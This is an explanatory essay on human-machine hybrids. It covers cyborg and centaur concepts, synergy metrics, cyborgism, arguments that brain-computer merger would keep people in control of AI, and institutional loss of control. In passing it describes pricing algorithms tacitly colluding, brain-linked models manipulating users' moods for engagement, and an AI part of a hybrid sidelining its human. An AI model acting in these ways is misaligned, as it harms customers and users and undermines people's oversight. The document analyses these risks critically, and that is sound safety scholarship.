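# Human-machine hybrids: cyborgs, human-AI pairs and mixed groups of people and AI

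## What counts as a human-machine hybrid

A human-machine hybrid is a system of people and machines whose results depend on both. The smallest contain one person, such as someone with paralysis who moves a cursor through electrodes in the brain, or an analyst who drafts reports with a language model (an AI system trained to predict text, the kind behind current chatbots). Larger ones include companies that run partly on AI agents (AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction) and markets where people and computer programs trade with each other. Doctors, psychologists, economists and computer scientists all study hybrids, under different names. They share an interest in whether people and machines do better together than apart, who controls the hybrid, and whether lessons from earlier hybrids apply to later ones.

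A cyborg is a person with machine parts joined to the body. A human-AI pair is one person and one AI system doing a task together. A mixed group is several people and one or more machines whose actions affect one another. These terms are tidier than those in the literature, which several fields coined for their own purposes.

### Where the words come from

The word "cyborg" comes from *Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960), which argued that altering an astronaut's body would be more logical than sending an earthly atmosphere along, which it likened to a fish carrying a little water onto land. The paper proposed drugs and devices that would extend the body's own self-regulation, such as its control of blood pressure and temperature. In one design, a sensor measures systolic blood pressure, a controller compares the reading with a target for conditions in space, and the difference sets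 the dose of a drug that raises or lowers the pressure. A suitable pump already existed, in the form of a capsule that could release as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days. A photo caption in the paper's original printing describes a 220-gram rat with such a pump under its skin as one of the first cyborgs.

Clynes and Kline wanted the cyborg's equipment to work without the person having to think about it. Someone who had to keep checking and adjusting equipment to stay alive would become "a slave to the machine", they wrote, whereas the cyborg would be free to explore. They made an exception for psychosis. An astronaut in a psychotic episode might refuse medication, so they recommended that a crewmate or someone on earth be able to trigger the injection remotely. So the paper that introduced the word "cyborg" already raised the question of who controls a machine inside a person's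 body.

Later writers have used "cyborg" and "hybrid" both more strictly and more loosely. In a paper for a symposium on hybrids at the Ars Electronica festival, Clarke (2005) counted interaction or even symbiosis between a person and a device as a hybrid only if it produced a new entity with significant new potentials. Clarke also distinguished prostheses, which replace a lost function, from orthoses, which extend what a body can do. An infrared sensor that fed its signal to the nerves would be an orthosis. *Cyborg Psychology*, a research group at MIT Media Lab, uses "cyborg" more loosely, describing people in general as turning into cyborgs as technology enters more of their lives, with or without an implant. The narrow sense is more useful for sorting evidence, since a device inside the body, unlike a chatbot, involves surgery, maintenance and the problem of removal.

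In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published six months before the cyborg paper, the psychologist Licklider (1960) proposed nearly the opposite kind of partnership, in which the machine takes part in conscious thinking. His model was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without a certain insect that in turn cannot eat without the tree. He distinguished this from two other arrangements. In a "mechanically extended man", the person supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. In a "humanly extended machine", engineers tried to automate everything, fell short, and left people to do the rest.

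In Licklider's symbiosis, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957, in which about 85% of his "thinking" time went into preparation such as finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that this was a sample of one. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he expected the arrangement to end once machines could do most of the thinking alone.

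Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research, shifted attention from the person to the system. By augmentation he meant increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, whether that meant solving them faster, better or at all. He attributed this capability to a human being together with the language, artifacts and methodology in which that person is trained, or H-LAM/T for short. He imagined an architect who specifies walls and floors at a screen, sees the building take shape on its hillside, and checks for glare, finding that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

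To show the reverse case, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower, less precise and more tiring, and he supposed that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records, calculated less and ended up with different concepts. Philosophers later developed a related idea, the extended mind. In Engelbart's framework, the same software with different training or a different method makes a different system, so a test result applies to the combination that the researchers tried and may not carry over to another office that buys the software.

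Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Intelligence*, defined hybrid intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence, on three conditions: people and machines perform the task collectively, they get better results than either could separately, and both keep improving by learning from each other. Their example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which trained on the moves of human experts, reached superhuman play and then changed how professionals play. Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, left mutual learning out of the definition itself and added that the machine should augment human intellect instead of replacing it. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, still call the 2019 definition the established one.

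Both definitions count only successful combinations as hybrid intelligence. A doctor and a diagnostic program that together do worse than the program alone would not qualify, so no experiment could find hybrid intelligence doing worse than its parts. The word "hybrid" on its own avoids this problem because it also covers combinations that fail.

In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) described mixed groups as networks of many people and many autonomous machines that influence one another. They argued that nobody can deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone. Machines behave differently from people, so their presence changes the outcome even if nobody notices them. People also treat machines differently from other people, and machines react to each other. Merely suspecting that machines are present can also change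 how people act.

Tsvetkova and colleagues leave out cyborgs, as Clarke had left out groups, and research on cyborgs has little connection to research on mixed groups. Hybrids can take many forms between these two. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, expect AI's role in human groups to vary from assistive tool to participating member. Hemmatian and colleagues treat all-human and all-AI groups as the boundary cases of a single framework, with every hybrid group between them.

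### Sorting hybrids by three questions

Three features are more useful than size for understanding how a hybrid works. Where the parts join (in a body, a workflow or an institution) bears on how hard the hybrid is to undo, and who makes the final decision bears on control. Whether the parts can still work separately bears on how much they depend on each other and how the hybrid can be measured.

| Hybrid | Where the parts join | Who makes the final decision | Can the parts work separately? |
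|---|---|---|---|
| Brain implant user | Body | The person picks the aim; software turns brain signals into movement | The person can, without the restored function; the device cannot |
| Chess centaur | Workflow | The person | Yes, both can play alone |
| Programmer directing AI agents | Workflow | The programmer, after many smaller choices by the agents | Depends on the task |
| Market with trading algorithms | Institution | Nobody | Any one trader can leave; the market would then behave differently |

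A centaur is a human-AI pair in which the person chooses between the machine's proposals and their own ideas. Akata and colleagues count "centaur" chess among the early successes of human-machine collaboration. Chess is the easy case because the player and the program can each play a whole game alone, so anyone can compare the pair with either one.

A brain-computer interface (a device that records or stimulates brain activity and links it to a computer) can split a decision between the person and the software. The person decides where a cursor should go, but the software has to infer this from electrical signals, and a wrong inference moves the cursor somewhere the person did not choose. The blood-pressure pump that Clynes and Kline imagined also connects to the body, but it was meant to work without the person deciding anything.

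The programmer formally has the final say, by accepting or rejecting the agents' code. If the programmer approves code faster than anyone could read it, that control is only nominal, and the arrangement starts to resemble Licklider's humanly extended machine. Whether the programmer and the agents could work separately depends on the job. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark that evaluates the human-AI pair as a unit, uses tasks in which neither side can get the best result alone. The tasks contain elements that the best coding agents cannot handle, and enough repetitive or low-level work to make doing it all by hand inefficient. Coding agents improve quickly, so a task that needed a person in late 2025 may not need one a year later.

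In the market, traders and algorithms each place orders that together determine the price, so nobody makes a final decision.

Experiments cover this grid very unevenly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments with human-AI systems, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Researchers have therefore mostly studied systems close to the centaur, and much less often ones that resemble a market or a team of agents with one supervisor.

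### Augmentation and synergy

"Better together" can mean two things, and Vaccaro and colleagues gave each a name. A hybrid shows augmentation if it does better than the person alone. It shows synergy if it does better than the better of the person alone and the machine alone. With H for the person's score, A for the AI's score and T for their score together:

augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A)

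Suppose a person working alone gets 60% of cases right, the AI alone gets 75%, and the two together get 70%. Augmentation is 70 − 60 = 10 points, and synergy is 70 − 75 = −5 points. The person does better with the AI, but the pair gets five fewer cases right in every hundred than the AI would alone. Synergy can never exceed augmentation, because max(H, A) is never smaller than H. A study that reports only augmentation can therefore make the hybrid look better than one that reports synergy.

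Vaccaro and colleagues describe similar results from a real experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%, so augmentation was 14 points and synergy was −4. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Augmentation and synergy were both 9 points in the bird task because people were more accurate than the AI.

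The right measure depends on the alternative to the hybrid. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, augmentation is the sensible measure. Where an organisation could run the machine by itself, it needs to know about synergy, at least on the dimensions the researchers scored. A person may also be there to carry responsibility or to catch a rare disaster, and average accuracy over a few hundred images would barely reflect either.

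Synergy also needs a score for each part alone, and this is where the third question of the grid comes back. A brain-computer interface without a brain has no score. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help, although these may be the tasks for which a hybrid is most worth having. Often the comparison is possible and researchers have not made it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, collected 1,955 comparisons between people with and without generative AI, and only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone. For the other 1,784 there is no telling whether the person's presence helped. (On average the pooled studies show augmentation without synergy.)

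Combining the results of such studies requires a common unit, because researchers may measure errors in one experiment, minutes in another and essay quality in a third. Hedges' g provides this unit by expressing the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected because small samples tend to exaggerate it. A g of 0.5 means that one group's average is half a standard deviation above the other's, which is conventionally considered a medium effect.

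### Why hybrids are a safety subject

Most tests of AI systems examine the model alone. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) describes how evaluators usually probe a model's capabilities and tendencies through isolated prompts and responses, without the users, interfaces and settings of real use. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) summarises a scheme by Weidinger and colleagues (2023) that distinguishes such tests from tests of people interacting with the system and tests of its effects on society and institutions. Weidinger and colleagues argue that testing the model alone gives early warning of harm but not sufficient evidence of it, because context determines whether a capability hurts anyone.

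According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models with comparable capability scores can behave differently and lead to different outcomes for their users, which is one reason to test the human-AI pair. The paper also describes several widely reported cases of harm that developed over many interactions rather than from a single response. A test that scores one answer at a time would miss those cases.

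Human-AI pairs also matter for deliberate misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring "harmful capability uplift", meaning what malicious tasks a person and an AI can accomplish together. This is a harmful form of augmentation, and synergy hardly matters, because someone with harmful intentions only needs to do better than they would have without the AI. For ordinary work, *UpBench* (2025) reports that Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) have called for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. Such tests are slower and noisier than automated benchmarks because they need human participants and their results depend on who those participants are.

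Mixed groups of people and AI can cause problems that tests of human-AI pairs do not detect. Safety researchers call an AI system aligned if it pursues what the people concerned want or would endorse. Trading algorithms typically serve their owners without regard for market stability, and Tsvetkova and colleagues list price spikes and crashes among the results, along with real gains in efficiency. They also report simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices at anti-competitive levels without communicating. Each of these algorithms could pass a test of whether it does what its owner wants, even if customers pay too much as a result.

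## The argument that joining people to AI would keep people in control

Most plans for controlling AI keep people and AI separate. People set limits on the system, inspect what it does and switch it off if necessary. Some technologists and safety researchers would rather join the two, on the theory that people cannot lose control to something they are part of. One version needs a fast link between the brain and a computer. Another, called cyborgism, needs only a screen and a keyboard, which a researcher uses to steer a language model at every step. Despite its name, cyborgism creates a human-AI pair and puts no machine parts in anyone's body.

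### The case for a fast link to the brain

Elon Musk co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016 partly to help people stay in control of AI. *Developing Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI* (Cussins, 2017) quotes his hope that a high-bandwidth brain interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how people can keep a system more capable than themselves doing what they want, and the usefulness problem is what people would still be good for.

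According to *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), from the news site 凤凰网, Musk estimated in a September 2026 interview with the Chinese broadcaster CCTV that a person communicates at no more than about 100 bits per second, while computers exchange trillions. (A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.) Musk said that for an AI used to computer speeds, talking to a person is like talking to a tree, and that anything that speeds up human communication would improve the alignment between people and machines. Musk conceded that present implants, which let paralysed people type and play games, are far too slow.

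Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects microscopic devices to connect the brain's neocortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that AI embedded in our bodies and brains would reflect our values because it would be us. After eight years of visits to Neuralink, Vance reports in *The Merge* that people in Silicon Valley call the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one "the Merge".

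The fullest recent statement of this argument is *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), a manifesto from October 2026. It starts from "the bandwidth problem", which is that AI grows more capable while people still direct it through keyboards, screens and clicks. Pugnet distinguishes alignment-by-control, which constrains the machine from outside, from alignment-by-integration, which couples human values and intentions to the machine directly. Pugnet argues that control can work for a few years but only integration will last, and that people can set the terms of the merger only until AI becomes too powerful to steer.

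Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. AI will become much more capable than unaided people.
2. People cannot control from outside a system that they can neither follow nor direct at its own speed.
3. What stops them from following and directing it is the slow connection between brains and computers.
4. A fast enough connection would make the AI part of the person.
5. Whatever is part of a person serves that person's goals.
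6. So people who merge with AI would stay in control of it.

Few people who worry about AI would dispute that it may surpass unaided people, or that people struggle to control what they cannot follow. The argument is weaker where it claims that the connection between people and AI is the obstacle to control, and weaker still where it claims that an AI joined to a person would serve that person's goals. Advocates of merger tend to assume this last claim without arguing for it.

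Pugnet proposes two other uses for brain interfaces. Researchers would use the brain as a design for an aligned intelligence, and they would train AI on brain recordings, which would show what people want more directly than their writing does. Neither use requires people to merge with AI. A laboratory could do both with volunteers, and no one else would need an interface.

Some advocates of merging with AI promise less than human control. *AI as IA* (2025) summarises Musk's reasoning as a choice between becoming obsolete and being radically augmented by merging with AI. Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, recommends merger "as a hedge against both extinction and irrelevance", and also recommends studying how and when to move people gradually out of specific oversight roles. Estep counts today's language models as an early stage of the merger because companies build them from human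 writing. He considers it a bias to expect the merged being to look human or to be more biological than computational. Such a merger might preserve something of humanity, but it would leave today's people in control of little.

### Cyborgism: steering a model that has no goals

In early 2023 Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous researcher called Janus proposed a way to join people to AI without surgery. They wanted only to speed up alignment research before someone builds an AI able to take power from people. They saw the danger in agency, meaning the pursuit of goals through planning and action. A base model, which is a language model not yet tuned into a helpful assistant, does not pursue goals in this sense. It continues the text it receives in whatever direction that text suggests. Janus had earlier called such models simulators, because they can imitate a character without having that character's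 aims.

If the person supplies every goal and plan and the model supplies only material, the pair can be more capable than the person alone without containing a second agent. *The Compleat Cybornaut*, a 2023 introduction to the cyborgism agenda, describes this as keeping agency, planning and goal-formation under human control. It distinguishes cyborgism from consulting an oracle (an AI that only answers questions), because an oracle might contain some of the machinery of an agent without people noticing.

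The main tool is a program called Loom. The user writes an opening, and the model produces several continuations, shown as branches of a tree. The user picks one, edits it or cuts it short, and asks for more continuations from that point. If the text drifts, the user goes back to an earlier fork and takes another branch. Over many hours, users learn which kinds of opening lead to which kinds of text. Kees and Janus preferred base models because tuning a model on human ratings, the usual way to make an assistant, narrows what it will write and makes it behave more like something with preferences.

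The claim that only the person steers is too strong, even for a model without goals. Suppose a person uses Loom to write a 1,000-word text by making twenty choices, each from eight continuations. Each choice supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the person supplies 60 bits in total. The text has roughly 5,000 characters, and English carries about one bit per character, so the person has contributed a little over 1% of the text's information. Those choices may still determine where the text goes, but the person can pick only from what the model offers or type something, which is slower. If the model's suggestions lean one way, the text will too, and the person may never see the branch that would have revealed this.

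Kees and Janus described three ways the plan could fail. First, it might not work. Their evidence was anecdotal, and Janus, who had spent months with GPT-3, reported that it had been of little direct help with alignment research and useful mainly for understanding what such models are like. Second, the plan might directly improve AI capabilities, because almost anything that makes a model more useful also makes it more like an agent. They gave the example of a missile, whose shape and launcher an engineer can improve, but which past a certain point needs an onboard computer to steer itself if it is to hit more targets. For the same reason, they warned, people would be tempted to record the human half of the cyborg and train a model to replace it. Third, and most worrying to them, ordinary AI developers might adopt the same tools and speed up too.

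Researchers worked on cyborgism in 2023 at AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two training programmes for safety researchers. The forum LessWrong still collects posts on the subject, and its *Cyborgism* page lists a few successors. One is Pantheon, an interface by Sofia Vanhanen and Kees in which language models comment on a user's thoughts as the user writes them down. Another is a 2024 post by Abram Demski, who had found language models much more helpful for programming than for alignment research. He thought this gap was itself a safety problem, and it is close to the outcome Kees and Janus had feared most.

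Meanwhile, AI companies trained their models to plan and act, and agents became the normal way to use them. Estep reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and that the engineers mostly direct and review. An engineer who hands over a task and reads the result an hour later is not steering in the cyborgist sense, because the agent has made all the choices in between. Anyone with access to a base model can still work the cyborgist way, but they will be much slower than a colleague who delegates.

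### Is a part of your mind under your control?

Both proposals draw on the idea that a tool can become part of a person. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, explain how that might happen by comparing two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, where he writes everything important, and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, Otto believed it before he looked it up. Their general principle, parity, is that if we would call a process part of thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it that when it happens outside.

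"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook, but not every book in the library, as part of his mind because he always has the notebook with him, can easily get at the information in it, and automatically accepts what it contains. The paper adds that Otto consciously endorsed each entry in the past, though it leaves some doubt about whether this is necessary.

A language model only partly fits this list. A phone makes it constantly and easily available, and some users accept its answers automatically. But nobody has previously endorsed a sentence that the model has just generated. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark remained optimistic about the newer technology, provided that people learn when to trust it. Clark argues that people have always built hybrid thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that using generative AI continues this practice.

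In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) applied the theory to AI before chatbots were common. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the body that is coupled to a person and improves their thinking, and whose removal takes away all of that benefit or more. The loss can exceed the gain because people adapt. Someone who scored 60 on a test before getting an extender, 80 with it and 55 after losing it would have gained 20 points and then lost 25. They contrast extenders with AI systems that work on their own, and they list interference and control among the problems extenders raise, since whoever can alter the extender can alter how its user thinks.

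Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further and make the extended mind a theory of alignment. They argue that because AI already helps direct people's attention and frame their choices, safety has to come from "co-regulation", in which the person and the AI limit each other, rather than from constraining a separate system. They also describe how this goes wrong through "cognitive surrender", in which a person hands over judgement to the machine without thinking about it. They hold that AI can act before conscious deliberation begins, at a level that ordinary oversight does not reach.

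None of this supports the step from "part of me" to "serves my goals". A phobia, a craving or a tune stuck in my head is part of my mind, but I don't control it. I can also control a car without its being part of my mind. In the extended mind, a condition that helps make a device part of the mind can even reduce the user's control. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he does not check it. If a relative secretly changed 53rd Street to 63rd, he would confidently walk to 63rd. The better a device meets this condition of automatic acceptance, the less its user examines it, so Clark's advice to learn when to trust AI asks users to withhold the acceptance that would help make it part of their minds.

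A defender of merger can reply that people do not inspect their own memory either, and that parents, advertisers and hormones all shape what they want, yet nobody concludes that they have no control over their lives. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands complete self-inspection. It is less reassuring when a company owns the AI, because the company can replace the model overnight with a version that serves its revenue targets, which it cannot do to a person's hippocampus.

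*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes how this problem could arise with models linked to the brain. A model trained to maximise speed or engagement might learn to nudge its user's moods and choices towards those ends, and the user might explain the results away. The paper cites choice blindness, the failure to notice that one has received something other than what one chose. In the experiment that introduced the term, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces, asked which they preferred, and then secretly handed them the other one. On most trials people did not notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Someone whose implant had changed their mind might give reasons for the change just as readily.

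This makes control hard to measure from inside the hybrid. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. But mutual information is symmetrical:

I(person; AI) = I(AI; person)

A person who steers the AI perfectly and a person whom the AI steers perfectly get the same score. Their other suggestion, to measure how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions, comes closer to measuring control, although a stubborn person who rejects good advice would score well on it. An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could change what the person wants and see whether the system follows, then change the system's aims and see whether the person notices.

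The argument also assumes that the person stays the same. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025), which models brain implants and lab-grown brain tissue as ways to keep up with AI, lists doubts about whether consent is authentic among the risks of the implants. If an implant influences what a person wants, the person's agreement to keep using it proves little. Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, concludes that enhancement implants raise fundamental questions about who we are and ought to be. These questions matter to the control argument because an AI can serve "the person's goals" only if that phrase means something stable.

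### Whether a faster link would help

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought brain interfaces were unlikely to lead to greater-than-human intelligence. Surgery risks infection, bleeding and displaced electrodes, which a paralysed person may accept but a healthy one should not. Devices outside the body can do most of what a healthy person might want from an implant, and they are easier to upgrade. People also already have an excellent input channel in the retina, which sends nearly 10 million bits per second to a large visual system in the brain, and the slow part is making sense of that information.

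Bostrom also saw a problem with sending thoughts directly between brains. Computers can exchange files because they share formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so a pattern of activity that means "justice" in one person's brain is meaningless in another's. A translator would have to understand the ideas, and Bostrom guessed that building one would be about as hard as building human-level AI. The hopeful reply was that the brain might learn to use the implant by itself, as it does with other signals. Brains can do this with fairly simple signals, but nobody has shown that they can do it with complex thoughts.

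AI has improved a great deal since 2014, so it may now be possible to build the translator. That would make the interface more feasible but weaken the safety argument. If only a very capable AI can translate between brain and machine, somebody must align that AI before people can safely connect to it, and merger was supposed to solve the problem of aligning very capable AI.

A second line of attack measures how fast people think. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, whatever the task. They count how many different actions a person could have taken and ignore variations that make no difference, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A very good typist writes 120 words a minute, or 2 words a second. With 5 characters to a word and about 1 bit to a character of English:

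2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second

People take in information slowly even when the task involves hardly any movement, so slow fingers don't explain the low rate. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The rate is about 18 bits per second for memorising a shuffled pack of cards and about 5 for memorising binary digits.

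The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table puts reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and object recognition at 30 to 50. These higher rates do little to help Musk's argument, because they are still enormously lower than the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses take in. Meister told Scientific American that even with his brain wired to a computer, Musk could communicate with it no faster than by telephone.

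Musk's own numbers also weaken the merger argument. A trillion bits per second is ten billion times faster than 100 bits per second. An implant that made people a thousand times faster, which nobody knows how to build, would still leave AI ten million times faster than people.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why more electrodes need not mean faster thought. "Bandwidth" can refer to how many signals the interface records, how many distinct brain states a computer can decode from them, or how much the person can select, confirm and express. More electrodes directly increase the number of signals recorded and improve decoding up to a point. The gains are real, especially for someone whose natural channels no longer work. But the person still has to form the next intention, and more electrodes may not speed that up at all.

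Jiang adds that a decoded brain state becomes a person's expression only when they select and authorise it. A powerful interface could pick up a word that someone is considering, suppressing or merely reading silently. The decoder may be right that the word is active in the brain, but the person may not want to say it. This also weakens Pugnet's plan to train AI on brain signals, because the AI would learn from impulses that people reject as well as from intentions they stand by. Most of the extra bandwidth that Musk wants would carry signals that people had no time to approve.

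One reply is that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies for ordinary tasks, so a faster inner stream of plans or meanings might exist. Jiang accepts that its size is an open question. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle objects that decisions are only part of life. Angle runs the implant maker Paradromics and so has an interest in the matter, but the examples are good. Telling a robot to play golf transmits all the necessary decisions but is much less fun than playing. An AI copilot that takes over most of the movement when a user lifts a cup reduces the user's agency, even if the cup reaches their mouth. A slow mind can also still need a detailed interface, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate of only a few characters. These points support building better implants for people who need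 them, but leave open whether anyone could use one to control a superhuman AI.

The more serious reply is that control does not need much bandwidth. At 10 bits per second, a person can choose among 1,024 options every second. A captain steers a ship weighing thousands of tons with a few words an hour, because the crew understand the orders, carry them out honestly and report trouble. Alignment research tries to make AI do the same. If it succeeds, a keyboard is fast enough for people to control AI, and if it fails, a faster connection joins them more closely to an AI that may not obey.

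### The slow human

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that even if the merger worked at first, it would not last. The AI part would keep improving while the brain did not, so the person would become the bottleneck of the combined system. Eventually the AI part would leave the person out, either openly or by not waiting for them. Licklider expected something similar in 1960, when he predicted that his human-computer symbiosis would last only for a limited time.

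Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the cost of keeping the person in. If a share p of the work speeds up by a factor s and the rest stays at human speed, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With an infinitely fast AI, the second term is zero and the hybrid can be at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast as a person. That limit is two if the AI does half the work, ten if it does 90%, and a hundred if it does 99%. A rival who removes the person altogether has no such limit. Cyborgism is especially vulnerable to this competition because it asks the person to make choices throughout.

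Kurzweil would answer that the person grows, since the machine part is also them. But if a mind starts out half biological and half machine, and the machine half doubles every year, the biological part makes up about 0.1% of the whole after ten years. The result may still be the same person, as an adult is the same person as the child. But if the biological part disagreed with the rest, it is hard to see what would make it prevail.

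A better answer is that people's authority does not depend on their speed. Shareholders do not make a company faster, yet they can dismiss its directors. Laws could require a person to take part in certain decisions, as some already do, and if every competitor has to wait for a person, none gains by removing its own. But the hybrid's safety would then depend on rules and their enforcement, which merging people with AI was meant to make unnecessary. The person could also still be a figurehead, with no more real control than a programmer who approves code without reading it. In experiments, human-AI pairs do not on average outperform the better of the two working alone, so where the AI is better, there will be strong pressure to let the person simply approve its decisions.

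### People are not safe components either

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, disputes the assumption that the human half of a hybrid can be trusted. AI researchers worry that a system will behave well in familiar conditions and badly in new ones, or that someone will find inputs that make it misbehave. Dai points out that people have similar problems, which he calls "human safety problems". Their values developed in a world where nobody could copy minds or rule a galaxy, and may lead them to terrible choices once AI makes such things possible. Skilled persuaders can talk people into things. Power also changes people, and merging with a very capable AI would give a person a great deal of it.

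An AI that faithfully served its user could therefore still do harm by giving the user options that human judgement is not equipped to handle. Merging the two seems worse in one respect, because a separate AI can at least refuse a request or ask its user to wait before deciding. If merger makes the AI's goals identical to the person's, it removes that check along with the conflict between their goals.

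Dai does not conclude that people should give up control. One response is to move power to AI systems that engineers have designed from the start to be safe, but another is to use AI to help people reflect morally and philosophically before they act. *On Controllability of AI* argues that there is no comfortable position between human control and AI control, because people in control may give contradictory or malevolent orders, and if AI is in control, people are not. That is too simple, since constitutions, courts and second opinions exist to avoid relying on a single ruler of any kind. But those arrangements involve many separate people, and an argument about one person merged with one AI leaves them out.

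The omission matters because the argument treats one person staying in control as if it meant everybody staying in control. If the argument worked, merging would give control to those who had merged, beginning with whoever could afford it or had the power to order it. This leads to the worry that brain interfaces could support a permanent tyranny.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The Totalitarian Threat*, argued that totalitarian regimes tend to soften when a leader dies and the successors have lost faith, and that they suffer by comparison with freer countries nearby. He feared that new technology and a world government could remove these weaknesses. A brain interface that detected disloyalty before anyone acted on it would remove another, because plots and defections grow from private doubt. An interface that instilled loyalty could prevent the doubt from forming. The Morningside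 Group, the 27 scientists and ethicists whom Cussins describes, warned in 2017 of a path towards technology that could decode mental processes and directly manipulate the brain mechanisms behind intentions, emotions and decisions. According to *AI as IA*, the American and Chinese militaries are reportedly considering brain interfaces for silent communication and faster decisions, so soldiers and commanders may be among the first healthy people to have them.

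Present devices are far from being able to write a political belief into someone's head. In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, Kozai (2026) compares electrical stimulation of the brain to putting a charge on the wires that run to every office in a building, so that everyone notices something but nobody receives a message. Patients with electrodes in the brain's hand area report buzzing, tapping or cooling, and stimulation of the visual area produces separate spots that do not form a picture. A government would also have to operate on its whole population, although implanting devices in only its generals, guards and senior officials would cover most of the people able to overthrow it.

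Surveillance needs much less capable technology than mind control does. Jiang points out a problem for communication, which is that a decoded state is not yet something the person has chosen to express. This would not hinder secret police, because they would not need the person to confirm anything. A detector that was wrong a third of the time might frighten people almost as much as an accurate one.

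## The argument that societies of people and AI could slip out of human control

A person who merged with an AI would still live under a government, buy from companies and share a culture with other people. Several theories therefore treat a whole institution or society as the hybrid. They describe how people could lose control of it even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

### The cyborg leviathan

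In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man" that people make for their own protection. David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023) also applies the comparison to corporations and AI. Blake Smith's review of the book places Runciman in a long line of theorists who thought bureaucracies have their own way of thinking, because their routines restrict what the people inside them do spontaneously. For instance, a tax office should reach the same decision about a return whichever clerk handles it.

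Anders Sandberg's talk *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, which shares its title with a co-authored book, starts from the idea that tools can be part of thinking. He argues that laws, markets and even queues extend human thought because they solve coordination problems that no individual could solve alone. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* gives the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of how prices help people coordinate. A price compresses much information about production into one number, so a manufacturer can respond to a shortage of tin without knowing which mine has closed. Sandberg's continuity thesis is that anyone who accepts that laws and markets extend thought should accept that software can too. He calls the result a "cyborg leviathan", and it doesn't require anyone to have an implant.

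Institutions have so far needed people who act for themselves. A market needs buyers and sellers, and an office that loses a clerk has to find another. Sandberg expects AI to weaken this dependence, so that producing wealth could stop requiring human autonomy. Such a society might be safe, rich and extremely well coordinated, while its people depended on institutions that no longer needed them. Sandberg asks whether people can have the coordination "without losing a liveable niche for humanity".

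This worry leads to a demand for "second-order alignment", which means aligning the whole institution, including its people and machines, and not only each AI system in it. A benefits office, for example, might use one AI system to minimise wrongful payments, another to minimise processing time, and a third to minimise the number of successful appeals. Each system could do exactly what its manager asked, and a woman entitled to a benefit could still get a refusal within seconds and have no real chance of overturning it.

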